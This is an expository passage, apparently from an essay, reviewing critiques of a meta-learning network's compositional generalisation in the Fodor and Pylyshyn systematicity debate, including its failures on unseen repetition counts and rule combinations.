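Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, questioned how new the test languages were. Apart from which word had which meaning, 179 of the 200 validation languages used a combination of rules that was already in the training data. The network might therefore have recognised a familiar combination and only had to work out what each word meant. It also did badly on some languages, getting 41%, 52% and 54% of the answers right in the worst three. In one of those, it confused "twice" with "thrice".

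Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, kept the original examples and changed the final instruction. They tried 100 new instructions with every assignment of words to colours. The network was always right on 51 of the instructions, sometimes right on 24 and never right on 25. Irrelevant details also affected its answers. On one instruction, it was right 62% of the time when green was the colour missing from the examples of combined words, and 16% when yellow was.

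The most striking failures involve repetition. The training languages included words that repeat a colour between two and eight times, but the network could not learn a word that means "repeat nine times", or even one that means "repeat once". When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a new network without any rules of length four, it could not reliably learn them, even though it had seen rules of lengths three and five.

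A network trained this way seems to generalise mainly along the dimensions that vary in its data. The 100,000 languages differed greatly in their words, colours and combinations of rules, but none had a rule that produced nine circles. Adding variety along the missing dimension doesn't always help. When Goodale and Mascarenhas made all lengths from two to eight equally common in training, the network struggled to generalise at all. Chan and colleagues also found that the shape of a distribution matters, so diversity isn't a single quantity that can simply be increased.

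Goodale and Mascarenhas also argue that even perfect scores would not answer Fodor and Pylyshyn, who wanted an explanation of why minds are systematic, not just a network that behaves systematically. Lake and Baroni could reply that people are not perfectly systematic either, and that children may become more systematic through practice.

That reply would be stronger if people also failed on the new instructions. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly doubt that they would, and it is hard to imagine an adult who can learn "three times" and "five times" but not "four times". However, the two researchers tested only networks, so nobody yet knows how well people would do on the 49 instructions that the network sometimes or always got wrong.
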